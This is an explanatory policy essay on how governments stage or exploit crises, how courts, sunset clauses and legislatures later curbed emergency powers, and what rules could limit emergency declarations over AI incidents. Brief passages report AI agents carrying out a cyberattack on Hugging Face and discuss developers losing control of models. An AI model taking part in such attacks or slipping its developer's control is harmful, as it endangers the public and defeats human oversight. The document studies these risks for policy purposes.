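Staging an event has usually required accomplices. Naujocks revealed the Gleiwitz raid, and South Korean prosecutors built their case on the actions of military officers. AI might reduce the number of people who need to know. Forethought makes this argument about secret weapons programmes, where AI systems could do the work of human researchers who might otherwise alert the authorities. It also applies to a staged cyberattack, which a few people could direct. It applies much less to an operation that needs aircraft, explosives or troops, at least until machines can replace soldiers.

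However, AI systems also leave records. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files during the July attack, and investigators could read them afterwards. A human conspirator may keep a secret for life, but an auditor or court can uncover one as soon as it gets access to a company's server logs. Whether AI makes plots easier to hide therefore depends greatly on who controls the logs.

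The threat of punishment also depends on the leader losing power. Yoon is in prison because the Assembly and the Constitutional Court removed him and an independent prosecutor then investigated him. A leader who expects the new emergency powers to keep him in office has less reason to fear a trial.

#### The chance that no window opens

A convincing fake, like many real disasters, can fail to change policy. Suppose a staged event has a 50 per cent chance of going unexposed until the vote, a 20 per cent chance of opening a crisis policy window if it does, and a 50 per cent chance of then producing the measure its author wants. The overall chance of success is 5 per cent. If better AI raised the first figure to 90 per cent, the overall chance would still be only 9 per cent, because legislators would be just as able to block the measure.

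Waiting for a real crisis may offer better odds than staging one. In the earlier example, an actor has plans for 20 crises, each 3 per cent likely in a given year. If each real crisis has the same 10 per cent chance of opening a window and producing the measure, the chance of at least one success over three years is about 16 per cent (1 − 0.997⁶⁰), and the actor has committed no crime. These figures are invented, but an AI that makes it easy to prepare for many crises would weaken the case for staging one.

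A leader who expects to lose the next election or go to prison before a suitable crisis arrives gains nothing by waiting. Such a leader may try to manufacture a crisis despite poor odds of success, and a head of state can also classify the evidence and put the armed forces on alert. A rule requiring independent investigators to verify an incident before new powers take effect would matter most against this kind of leader.

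Fakes may also make real emergencies harder to act on. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from dismissing true reports as fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who falsely claimed that a written report of a scandal was misinformation regained some support, but the tactic mostly failed against video. People may trust video less as AI fakes improve. An executive that wanted to avoid action could then dismiss genuine footage of a disaster, and a crisis policy window might not open when the public needed it.

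## What constrained crisis powers afterwards?

South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law within hours in December 2024 because enough members reached the chamber to vote. Crisis powers have usually lasted much longer. After the crises of 2001, 2008 and 2020, expiry dates, courts, auditors, voters and later laws limited what governments could do, but these limits took between about ten weeks and more than 18 years to take effect.

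### Sunset clauses

The USA PATRIOT Act's sunset clause set 16 provisions to expire on 31 December 2005, a little over four years after the Act became law. As the date approached, the House passed a renewal bill that would have made most of them permanent. On 16 December, the day the Senate was due to vote on ending debate, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had been listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants. The motion failed, with 52 of the 60 votes it needed. Senator Chuck Schumer said the report had greatly influenced his vote.

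Congress extended the old provisions twice, for five weeks each time, while senators negotiated. The sunset clause led to a real debate and some modest safeguards, but the renewal that President Bush signed on 9 March 2006 made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It extended the other two, roving wiretaps and section 215, until the end of 2009. Section 215 let the FBI demand business records, and the renewal gave companies that received such a demand a clearer right to challenge it in court.

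#### The 2015 reform

In May 2006, two months after the renewal, the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance let the National Security Agency start using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers and the length of each call. Congress extended section 215 several more times up to 2011. But the programme was classified, and many members knew too little about it to judge properly the power they were extending, if they knew about it at all.

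In June 2013 journalists revealed the programme using documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew section 215 unchanged but could not find the votes even for a two-month extension, so the provision lapsed on 1 June. The next day Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored section 215 but ended bulk collection. Officials then had to ask phone companies for records linked to a particular search term, such as a suspect's number.

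The deadline helped the reformers because McConnell could not keep the programme simply by blocking their bill. But the reformers also needed Snowden's leak. The reform came almost two years after the leak and more than 13 years after the PATRIOT Act.

#### The 2020 lapse

The remaining temporary powers were next due to expire on 15 March 2020. The House passed a renewal in time, but the Senate did not, so the powers lapsed. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the deadline. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders cancelled the vote on it.

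The powers lapsed more than 18 years after the attacks. Trump's anger at the FBI for surveilling a former campaign adviser probably did more to prevent a renewal than any judgement about whether they were still needed.

#### The Coronavirus Act

The six-monthly reviews of Britain's Coronavirus Act did little to limit its temporary powers. The House of Commons voted to continue them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. The Act's two-year limit was more effective, and most of the powers expired on schedule in March 2022, partly because vaccines had made the disease less dangerous and few people wanted to keep them. After the 2001 attacks, by contrast, nobody could say when the danger of terrorism had passed.

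The 2001 force authorisation had no sunset clause. Later presidents used it against groups that did not exist in 2001, including Islamic State. When Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations against Iraq in December 2025, it left this one in place.

### Courts and detention after 9/11

Posner and Vermeule describe a pattern in American history in which judges stay quiet at the start of an emergency and reassert themselves as the fear fades. In 2003, for example, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to closed deportation hearings, even though lower courts had disagreed about them, which is normally a strong reason to take a case. The Court did not rule on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004.

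#### Hamdi, June 2004

American forces took custody of Yaser Hamdi, a United States citizen, in Afghanistan in late 2001. The government held him in naval prisons without charge and did not let him meet a lawyer until February 2004. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* on 28 June 2004, more than 33 months after the September 11 attacks. Under the main opinion, the 2001 force authorisation allowed the government to detain enemy fighters, including citizens, but the government had to tell a citizen why it was holding him and give him a fair chance to dispute those reasons before a neutral decision-maker.

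Press coverage focused on the right to a hearing. Posner and Vermeule argue that the administration won most of what it wanted, because the Court accepted the detention power and suggested that a military tribunal could hold the hearing. Nine days later the Pentagon ordered such tribunals for the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The tribunals reviewed 558 men and decided that 38 were not enemy combatants. Hamdi never got his hearing, and the government sent him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004 after he agreed to give up his American citizenship.

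#### Hamdan, June 2006

Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, faced trial before a military commission, a special court that Bush had set up by order in November 2001. On 29 June 2006, four years and nine months after the September 11 attacks, the Supreme Court held that these commissions violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions.

The ruling stopped the trials only temporarily, because Congress authorised new commissions that October. In 2008, one of them convicted Hamdan of supporting terrorism but acquitted him of conspiracy. He had already served most of his five-and-a-half-year sentence and was back in Yemen before the end of the year. The ruling also led the Pentagon to tell its staff, within days, that basic Geneva protections against cruel treatment applied to all its detainees.

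#### Boumediene, June 2008

The 2006 law that created the new commissions also stopped Guantánamo prisoners from using habeas corpus, the right to ask a judge whether a detention is lawful. On 12 June 2008, six years and nine months after the attacks, the Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

Posner and Vermeule point out that the Court did not order anyone's release in either *Hamdan* or *Boumediene*, so each ruling only led to more legal process. That process led a federal judge to order the release of Lakhdar Boumediene and four other men in November 2008, and Boumediene left for France the following May. But most prisoners who left Guantánamo did so because the executive decided to transfer them. It had already moved some 500 of the roughly 780 people it had held there by the time of the *Boumediene* ruling. The threat of court cases may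 have encouraged some of these transfers, so counting only court-ordered releases may understate what judges achieved.

#### Why these cases took so long

Judges can move much faster. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. The mills' owners knew what the government had done and had lawyers ready to sue at once, whereas Hamdi was in a military prison and his father had to start the case for him. Secrecy and lack of access to lawyers therefore explain part of the delay after 2001, along with judges' reluctance to overrule a president while people feared another attack.

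### Oversight of the bank rescue

The bank rescue law created two watchdogs, a special inspector general and a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel published its first report on 10 December 2008, ten weeks after Bush signed the law. Neil Barofsky, the inspector general, took office five days later. By then the Treasury had paid out more than $150 billion.

In February 2009 the panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other assets worth about $176 billion when it bought them. Barofsky's office had more practical power than the panel because it had criminal investigators. The investigators helped stop a planned $553 million payment to Colonial Bank, which was involved in a large mortgage fraud.

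Congress had also kept a chance to block the second half of the $700 billion. But the president could veto a resolution to block it, so opponents would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to be sure of success. The Senate rejected such a resolution by 52 to 42 in January 2009. The House voted to block the money a week later, too late to have any effect.

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation, cut the ceiling to $475 billion and barred new rescue programmes. By then, more than 21 months after the original law, the panic had ended, and the Treasury's authority to make new commitments was due to expire that October anyway. The Act also stopped the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power to rescue a single company, as it had done with AIG, and this limit may matter more in a future crisis.

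The Treasury eventually spent $443.5 billion, but in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the final cost at about $31 billion. The Treasury made a profit on its bank shares but lost money on carmakers and on help for homeowners, much of which it never expected to get back. Most companies recovered and repaid the government, so we can't infer from the low cost how much the watchdogs saved.

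### Limits on pandemic powers

#### Michigan

Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. A 1976 law let her use emergency powers for 28 days, or longer if the legislature agreed. The Republican legislature refused to extend them beyond 30 April. Whitmer continued under a 1945 law that had no time limit.

On 2 October, almost seven months after the first declaration, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the 1945 law was unconstitutional because it delegated too much of the legislature's power to the governor. All seven justices agreed that she had no authority under the 1976 law after April.

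Three days later the state health department, whose director Whitmer had appointed, required masks and limited gatherings under a public health law, so many people's daily lives changed little. But health orders could not replace everything the governor had done. Whitmer had to negotiate with the legislature over longer unemployment benefits, for example.

#### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, could declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it himself. In June 2020 the legislature passed a resolution to end the pandemic emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that Wolf could veto it, and he did.

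The legislature then proposed changes to the state constitution, which voters narrowly approved on 18 May 2021. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority in each chamber can end it sooner without the governor's consent. Legislators used the new power to end the pandemic emergency on 10 June, 15 months after Wolf had declared it.

The change also affected an older emergency, which Wolf had kept in force since 2018 to respond to opioid deaths. It ended in August 2021 because the legislature did not extend it. A short time limit makes abuse harder, but it can also end a programme that some people still consider necessary.

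#### Hungary

Hungary's first decree law had no end date, but parliament repealed it on 16 June 2020, 11 weeks after passing it. By duration alone, it was one of the shortest crisis powers of the pandemic.

On the same day, parliament passed another law that created a new kind of emergency, the "health crisis", which the government could declare on the advice of the chief medical officer and renew every six months without a vote in parliament. The government declared a second state of danger that November. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger, and the government declared one over Ukraine the same day.

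The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes Hungary as having been under successive, sometimes overlapping emergencies since 2015, when the government declared one over migration. These emergencies often gave ministers powers unrelated to the crisis. The first law ended, as critics had demanded, but the government's power to rule by decree returned in other forms.

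### Standing emergency powers

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found that four national emergencies were still in effect. One dated from Franklin Roosevelt's response to the 1933 banking crisis, and the others from the Truman and Nixon presidencies. The discovery led Congress to end all four and pass the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to Little's article for History.com.

The National Emergencies Act requires a president to announce each emergency publicly. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can vote to end it earlier. The powers themselves come from other laws, including one about dumping rubbish at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. No law defines an emergency, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports.

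#### Why Congress rarely ends one

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not use such votes to override the executive. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and ending an emergency now requires a resolution that the president can veto. A president can therefore declare an emergency alone, but Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end it over a veto.

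In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to get money for a wall. Congress voted twice that year to end it. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto. Congress ended the pandemic emergency in April 2023 with President Biden's signature, but he had already planned to end it in May.

Party leaders can also avoid a vote, even though the Act gives members a way to force one within a fixed number of days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as "calendar days" for resolutions against Trump's first tariff emergencies, which stopped the countdown to a required vote.

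The Preamble counted 48 emergencies in effect, although the number changes. The oldest listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) dates from November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Trump renewed it in November 2025. Most of the others also support economic sanctions, and many have attracted little opposition. The total is therefore better evidence of how easily presidents renew emergencies than of how often they abuse them. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that Trump has used emergency powers more than his predecessors. It opens with Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel case that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

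#### The 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. On 1 February 2025 Trump used it to announce tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. On 2 April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from almost every country.

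Five small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in one case, and two other small businesses did so in another. Lower courts ruled for them in 2025 but let the government keep collecting the tariffs while it appealed. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the 1977 law does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that tariffs are a form of tax and that the law's word "regulate" does not normally include the power to tax. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has said so clearly and set limits. In almost 50 years, no earlier president had read the law as giving them this power.

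The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports. Three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts, wrote that courts should require clear permission from Congress before accepting such a large delegation of power, even under emergency laws. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law's words was enough to decide the case.

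The Court decided what the law allowed once an emergency existed, but not whether the trade deficit, which the United States had run for decades, was really an emergency. A future president can therefore still declare an emergency for doubtful reasons and use the powers the law does grant.

The ruling came ten and a half months after the worldwide tariffs, a much shorter delay than the one between the 2001 attacks and *Hamdi*. By then the government had already collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Court left open whether importers would get refunds. Trump had moved faster than any court could. In April 2025 he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent within a week of announcing it, and to 125 per cent the next day.

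Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced replacement tariffs under section 122 of a 1974 trade law. This power is much narrower, as it limits tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days. It applies to "balance-of-payments deficits", and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) says it is unclear whether these include trade deficits. During the earlier case, the government's own lawyers had told a court that section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits.

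### How long each constraint took

| Constraint | Counting from | Delay | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of the bank rescue panel | Law signed, October 2008 | 10 weeks | Keep spending |
| Repeal of Hungary's first decree law | Law passed, March 2020 | 11 weeks | Declare a health crisis and rule partly by decree |
| Michigan ruling | Emergency declared, March 2020 | Almost 7 months | Issue similar health orders |
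| Tariff ruling | Worldwide tariffs announced, April 2025 | 10½ months | Impose temporary tariffs under another law |
| Pennsylvania's 21-day limit | Emergency declared, March 2020 | 14 months | Declare short emergencies |
| Cut in the bank rescue ceiling | Law signed, October 2008 | 21½ months | Spend up to $475 billion |
| *Hamdi* | Attacks of September 2001 | 33½ months | Detain enemy fighters after a basic hearing |
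| First PATRIOT Act renewal | Law signed, October 2001 | 4 years 4 months | Use all 16 provisions, with some new safeguards |
| *Hamdan* | Attacks of September 2001 | 4 years 9 months | Hold military trials once Congress approved them |
| *Boumediene* | Attacks of September 2001 | 6 years 9 months | Detain people, subject to review by a judge |
| Law ending bulk collection of phone records | PATRIOT Act signed, October 2001 | 13 years 7 months | Request records linked to a search term |

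The quicker constraints mostly concerned measures that people could see and that hurt them directly, such as tariffs on importers and governors' orders closing restaurants. The slowest concerned a secret programme. In several cases the government had a second legal power ready, so a quick defeat did not necessarily force it to change its policy much.

### Does government power ever fall all the way back?

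Robert Higgs, an American economist, developed the idea of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He claimed that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. For example, American federal spending was about 10 per cent of national income in 1940, rose above 40 per cent during the Second World War, and fell to about 11 per cent by 1948.

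Higgs (2009) argues in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that the ratchet involves more than spending: some emergency agencies keep operating, some laws remain in force, and court decisions become precedents for normal times. Above all, he says, people get used to a larger role for government and accept it more readily in the next crisis. He attributes this to opportunists inside and outside government who use each stage of a crisis to pursue their own goals.

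Posner and Vermeule criticised this theory in *Accommodating emergencies*, an article about civil liberties after the 2001 attacks. They argue that it lacks a mechanism that would make the executive's powers rise easily but not fall, and that it assumes people keep agreeing to emergency measures without noticing that these tend to become permanent. Executive power has grown over the long run, but they think changes in technology and population are more likely causes than a series of emergencies. Individual rights have also expanded over the same period, which a theory of constant loss does not explain.

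The National Emergencies Act supplies at least one such mechanism. The president alone can declare or renew an emergency, but ending it against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of Congress. In the tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that Congress may find it almost impossible to retrieve powers it gives away, because the president can veto a law that takes them back. The veto also protected the PATRIOT Act's permanent provisions from repeal.

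But governments do not always keep the powers they gain in a crisis. The bank rescue ended, and Congress left the Federal Reserve with less power to save individual companies than it had before 2008. Pennsylvania's governor also has weaker emergency powers than before the pandemic. After the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, Congress passed a law in 1971 that forbids detaining citizens without its authorisation. In *Hamdi*, however, the Court's main opinion found that authorisation in a 60-word resolution that did not mention detention.

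A crisis power seems most likely to last when its burdens are hidden or fall on a few people, an agency wants to keep it, and its opponents must pass a new law to end it. A sunset clause removes only the last of these conditions. The ratchet effect is therefore better seen as a risk that depends on how a power is designed than as a general law of politics.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

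Most of these cases come from a long-established democracy with strong courts. Researchers have compared many countries to find out whether emergencies damage democracy more generally.

Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019). They used data from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate each country's elections, courts, media and other institutions. They found 54 cases of substantial democratic decline in these ratings, as they reported in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They then compared periods with and without a declared emergency, allowing for differences such as wealth and inequality.

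An early version of the study *Autocratization by Decree* found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A later version put the figure at 75 per cent. These increases are relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, for example, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

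#### Cause or symptom?

A country may declare an emergency because its democracy is already in trouble. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this, and compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a step towards doing so. Controlling for wealth and inequality cannot remove this problem, because nobody can reliably measure a leader's intentions.

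Turkey shows how the two can combine. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had already tightened its control of the courts and media before the failed military coup of July 2016. Erdoğan then declared a state of emergency. Good Authority reported that his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. During the emergency, voters narrowly approved a new constitutional system that gave the president much greater power, and that system remained after the emergency ended in 2018.

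The Institute's study of Turkey, Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea finds that emergencies sped up democratic decline there. The Institute chose these countries because their democracies had declined, so the study cannot show how often emergencies have this effect. The Institute says that many democracies have come through emergencies undamaged.

#### The type of crisis

The reason for an emergency seems to affect whether governments abuse their powers. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined well-established democracies from 1973 to 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. A riot or an attempted coup, unlike an earthquake, gives a government opponents to arrest. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate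 the government, and well-designed emergency rules.

*Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, found instead that repeated natural disasters made democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, especially where the state was less able to respond to people's needs. It attributes the decline to emergency measures that become habitual. Both findings may be right, because Peltz looked only at established democracies and IGCC looked at repeated disasters. Lasting political damage may be more likely in a poorer country that floods every year than in a wealthy one that floods once.

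The pandemic was a large test of how governments use crisis powers in a natural emergency. In July 2020, Maerz reported in *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* that most democracies had responded with no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones. Maerz found worrying developments in 89 of 146 countries, but most of those 89 were already autocracies. After only four months, it was too early to tell whether temporary measures would become permanent.

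*Terrorism and democratic recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state, and a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, a country could keep tight control of its formal emergency powers and still become less democratic after an attack.

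#### When governments break the emergency rules

About nine in ten modern constitutions contain rules for emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) checked 853 emergency declarations against those rules and classed 115, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Some governments had no right to declare the emergency, while others broke the rules during it or kept it going too long. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocratic governments.

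They were also more common where the constitution listed more situations that could justify an emergency. This is surprising, because a government with more lawful reasons to declare an emergency should have less need to break the rules. The study shows only an association, so it cannot establish the cause. Countries with a history of abuse may write longer lists, or broad rules may make leaders less careful.

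*Emergencies* (2022) found that, after allowing for severity, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The result surprised the researchers, and it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because countries with weak public services may also be more likely to give their leaders strong powers. Supporters of strong emergency powers can argue that some abuse is worth accepting if the powers save lives, but this finding doesn't support the view that more executive power means a better response.

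### Eight doublings between 9/11 and Hamdi

Legal constraints take months or years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. METR measures AI progress by task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that task length was doubling about every four months, although the Institute used a stricter success rate of 80 per cent.

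The *Hamdi* ruling came on 28 June 2004, 1,021 days (about 33.5 months) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, it would double eight times in that period. If an AI system could do one-hour tasks on the day of an attack, its successors could do 256-hour tasks, equivalent to more than six working weeks, by the time of a similar ruling.

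The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, which would multiply task length by about 2,800 over the same 33 months. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which would multiply it by only 28. Nobody can be sure that the trend will last that long, either. METR already considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, because its tests contain too few of them.

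Even if the trend continued, a government would not become 256 times more powerful. METR mostly tests software tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. A president who wants to detain someone needs legal authority, a prison and guards who will obey, and AI that can complete longer tasks provides none of these. The detainee's lawyers could use better AI too, although it would not have helped Hamdi's lawyer during the two years when the government would not let the lawyer meet Hamdi.

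But AI can also expand an existing power by doing work the government lacks the staff to do, and this could happen while a court case is pending. A surveillance law might seem tolerable when it passes because officials can't read all the records it lets them obtain. By the time a court reviews the law three years later, AI might be able to read every record, and the judges would be ruling on a much more intrusive power than legislators thought they had approved.

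## Which rules set before a crisis could limit its misuse?

Courts, auditors and voters mostly limited crisis powers after governments had used them. A legislature can also set limits before a crisis, when it isn't rushed. In October 2026 Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law, proposed such limits for American governors in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He worries that fear of AI will lead officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. In such an event, many let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

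### Objective triggers

Under Frazier's first proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on verifiable findings, for example that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. A technical body independent of the company involved could make the finding. Neither public anxiety nor a company's unchecked warning would be enough. The rule would guard against leaders who exaggerate a threat or report an attack that did not happen.

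South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war, an armed conflict or a similar emergency. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it in December 2024 even though this condition had not been met. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had broken the constitution, long after the National Assembly had voted to end martial law. Such a condition can stop a leader at the time only if someone else has to confirm that it has been met before the powers take effect, or very soon afterwards.

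The facts about an attack may emerge in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, the public knew for five days that AI agents were responsible without knowing whose they were. A law could therefore require different evidence for different powers. Officials could be allowed to disconnect a power station from the internet on evidence of damage alone, but would need evidence of who was responsible before punishing a company or retaliating against a country.

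The rule does little against someone who causes real damage to meet the condition. It also fails if the leader appoints the experts who make the finding.

### Narrow lists of powers

Frazier also wants legislatures to specify which emergency powers apply to AI incidents, and to exclude the most sweeping, such as taking property or suspending unrelated laws. This would make it harder for a leader to use a real crisis for other purposes. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) reports that 42 governors can already suspend statutes or regulations during a disaster.

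Lists of emergency powers tend to reflect the last political argument. After the pandemic, Texas removed its governor's emergency power to restrict businesses. Fourteen states barred their governors from changing gun rules in an emergency, although according to Schwab no governor had tried to. Britain's planners made a similar mistake by preparing powers for influenza, and then faced a different disease. AI incidents are especially hard to plan for with such lists because they could affect hospitals, banks or weapons.

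### Expiry unless the legislature votes

Frazier would let a governor act at once, but an emergency declaration would lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approved it. Each renewal would need another vote and new evidence. In *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, Schmidt supports a federal version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

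If emergency powers lapse unless Congress approves them, their supporters must find a majority, whereas the National Emergencies Act puts that burden on opponents. Under the ARTICLE ONE rule, President Trump's 2019 border emergency would have lapsed without congressional approval, so his vetoes could not have kept it in force.

Schwab thinks these limits are dangerous. After the pandemic, sixteen states with about 43 per cent of the American population moved emergency powers from governors towards legislatures, and some declarations now last only ten days. He imagines a Montana wildfire that is only 40 per cent contained as the declaration's 21-day limit approaches. Too few of the state's part-time legislators, many of them ranchers and business owners, can gather to vote. Federal disaster aid could stall because in practice it depends on an active state declaration.

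He proposes that the legislature meet automatically in an emergency, receive fuller reports and be able to change specific orders. The emergency would not end just because members failed to vote.

Frazier and Schwab disagree about what should happen when a legislature does nothing. Frazier's rule might end a power people still need, while Schwab's might preserve one they no longer need. A state could combine the two by requiring the legislature to meet, remotely if necessary, a few days before the declaration expires. That would solve the problem in Montana, but not the one in Schwab's other example, where a hostile majority in Pennsylvania refuses to extend an emergency while a new virus spreads.

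As Pennsylvania's general counsel, Schwab worked on the executive's side of this argument. He acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested whether the new limits have made emergency responses worse.

Even a very short time limit on an emergency power cannot undo what a government has already done with it. In 14 days, officials could copy a private database and train an AI system on it, and the system would still exist after the power expired.

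### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* that each renewal of emergency powers should be harder to win than the last. After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then extend those powers for about two months. Another two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. In a 100-member senate, 41 opponents could block an extension after two months, and 21 could block one after six.

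Ackerman argued that terrorism seldom threatens the survival of an established democracy. The greater danger is that a government uses the panic to gain powers it never gives up, and requiring a simple majority to renew those powers may not prevent this. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, and the country has been under one since it was founded.

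Votes in past crises give a rough idea of how demanding 80 per cent would be:

| Vote | For and against | Share of votes cast | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, force authorisation, 2001 | 420–1 | Almost 100% | 97% |
| US House, USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 357–66 | 84% | 82% |
| UK Commons, Coronavirus Act review, September 2020 | 330–24 | 93% | 51% |
| UK Commons, Coronavirus Act review, March 2021 | 484–76 | 86% | 74% |
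| Hungarian parliament, decree law, 2020 | 137–53 | 72% | 69% |

Both British reviews would have passed the rule if it counted only votes cast, but failed if it counted all seats. More members might have turned up if the government had needed them, so we can't be sure the powers would have lapsed. Still, what the rule counts matters as much as the percentage it requires.

A government with enough seats to amend the constitution could also remove the rule. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's alliance had enough votes for the 60 per cent stage but not the 70 per cent stage, yet it held the two-thirds of seats needed to amend the constitution.

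A leader may avoid limits on emergency powers by using a different law. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's idea. Its parliament can extend a state of emergency once by simple majority, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted about two years.

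High thresholds also let a small minority demand unrelated favours in return for keeping a power that most people want. Ackerman himself also warned that an official emergency procedure might tempt governments to use it for "middling crises" that they would otherwise handle under ordinary law.

### Checking and escalating AI incidents

All these rules depend on somebody noticing an AI incident and reporting it to the right people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, including how severe the harm is and whether it could spread across borders. Of ten documented cases assessed against the criteria, five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither.

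One of the three cases involved military AI targeting, which the criteria exclude because existing regulations exclude it too. The same exclusion could allow a government's misuse of AI in a crisis to escape attention.

Gomez and colleagues found that existing laws often don't require anyone to report an incident until it has caused harm. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the trained model work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might discover the theft at once but never see the harm, which could happen much later and somewhere else. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The researchers want the same immediate escalation when an AI helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, when its weights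 leak, or when its developer loses control of it.

Legislatures could require companies to report near misses but require stronger evidence before anyone can declare an emergency. A false alarm that leads only to an investigation wastes some time, but one that activates emergency powers may give a leader the pretext he wanted to use them.

Someone also has to check the reports. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would make developers report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The executive would then decide who may check the facts it uses to justify an emergency. Congress could reduce this problem by appointing some of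 the reviewers itself.

Full checks may take longer than Frazier's 14 days. METR did not publish its conclusions about the July attack on Hugging Face until August. The rules could let a government declare an emergency based on a preliminary finding but require a fuller one to renew it.

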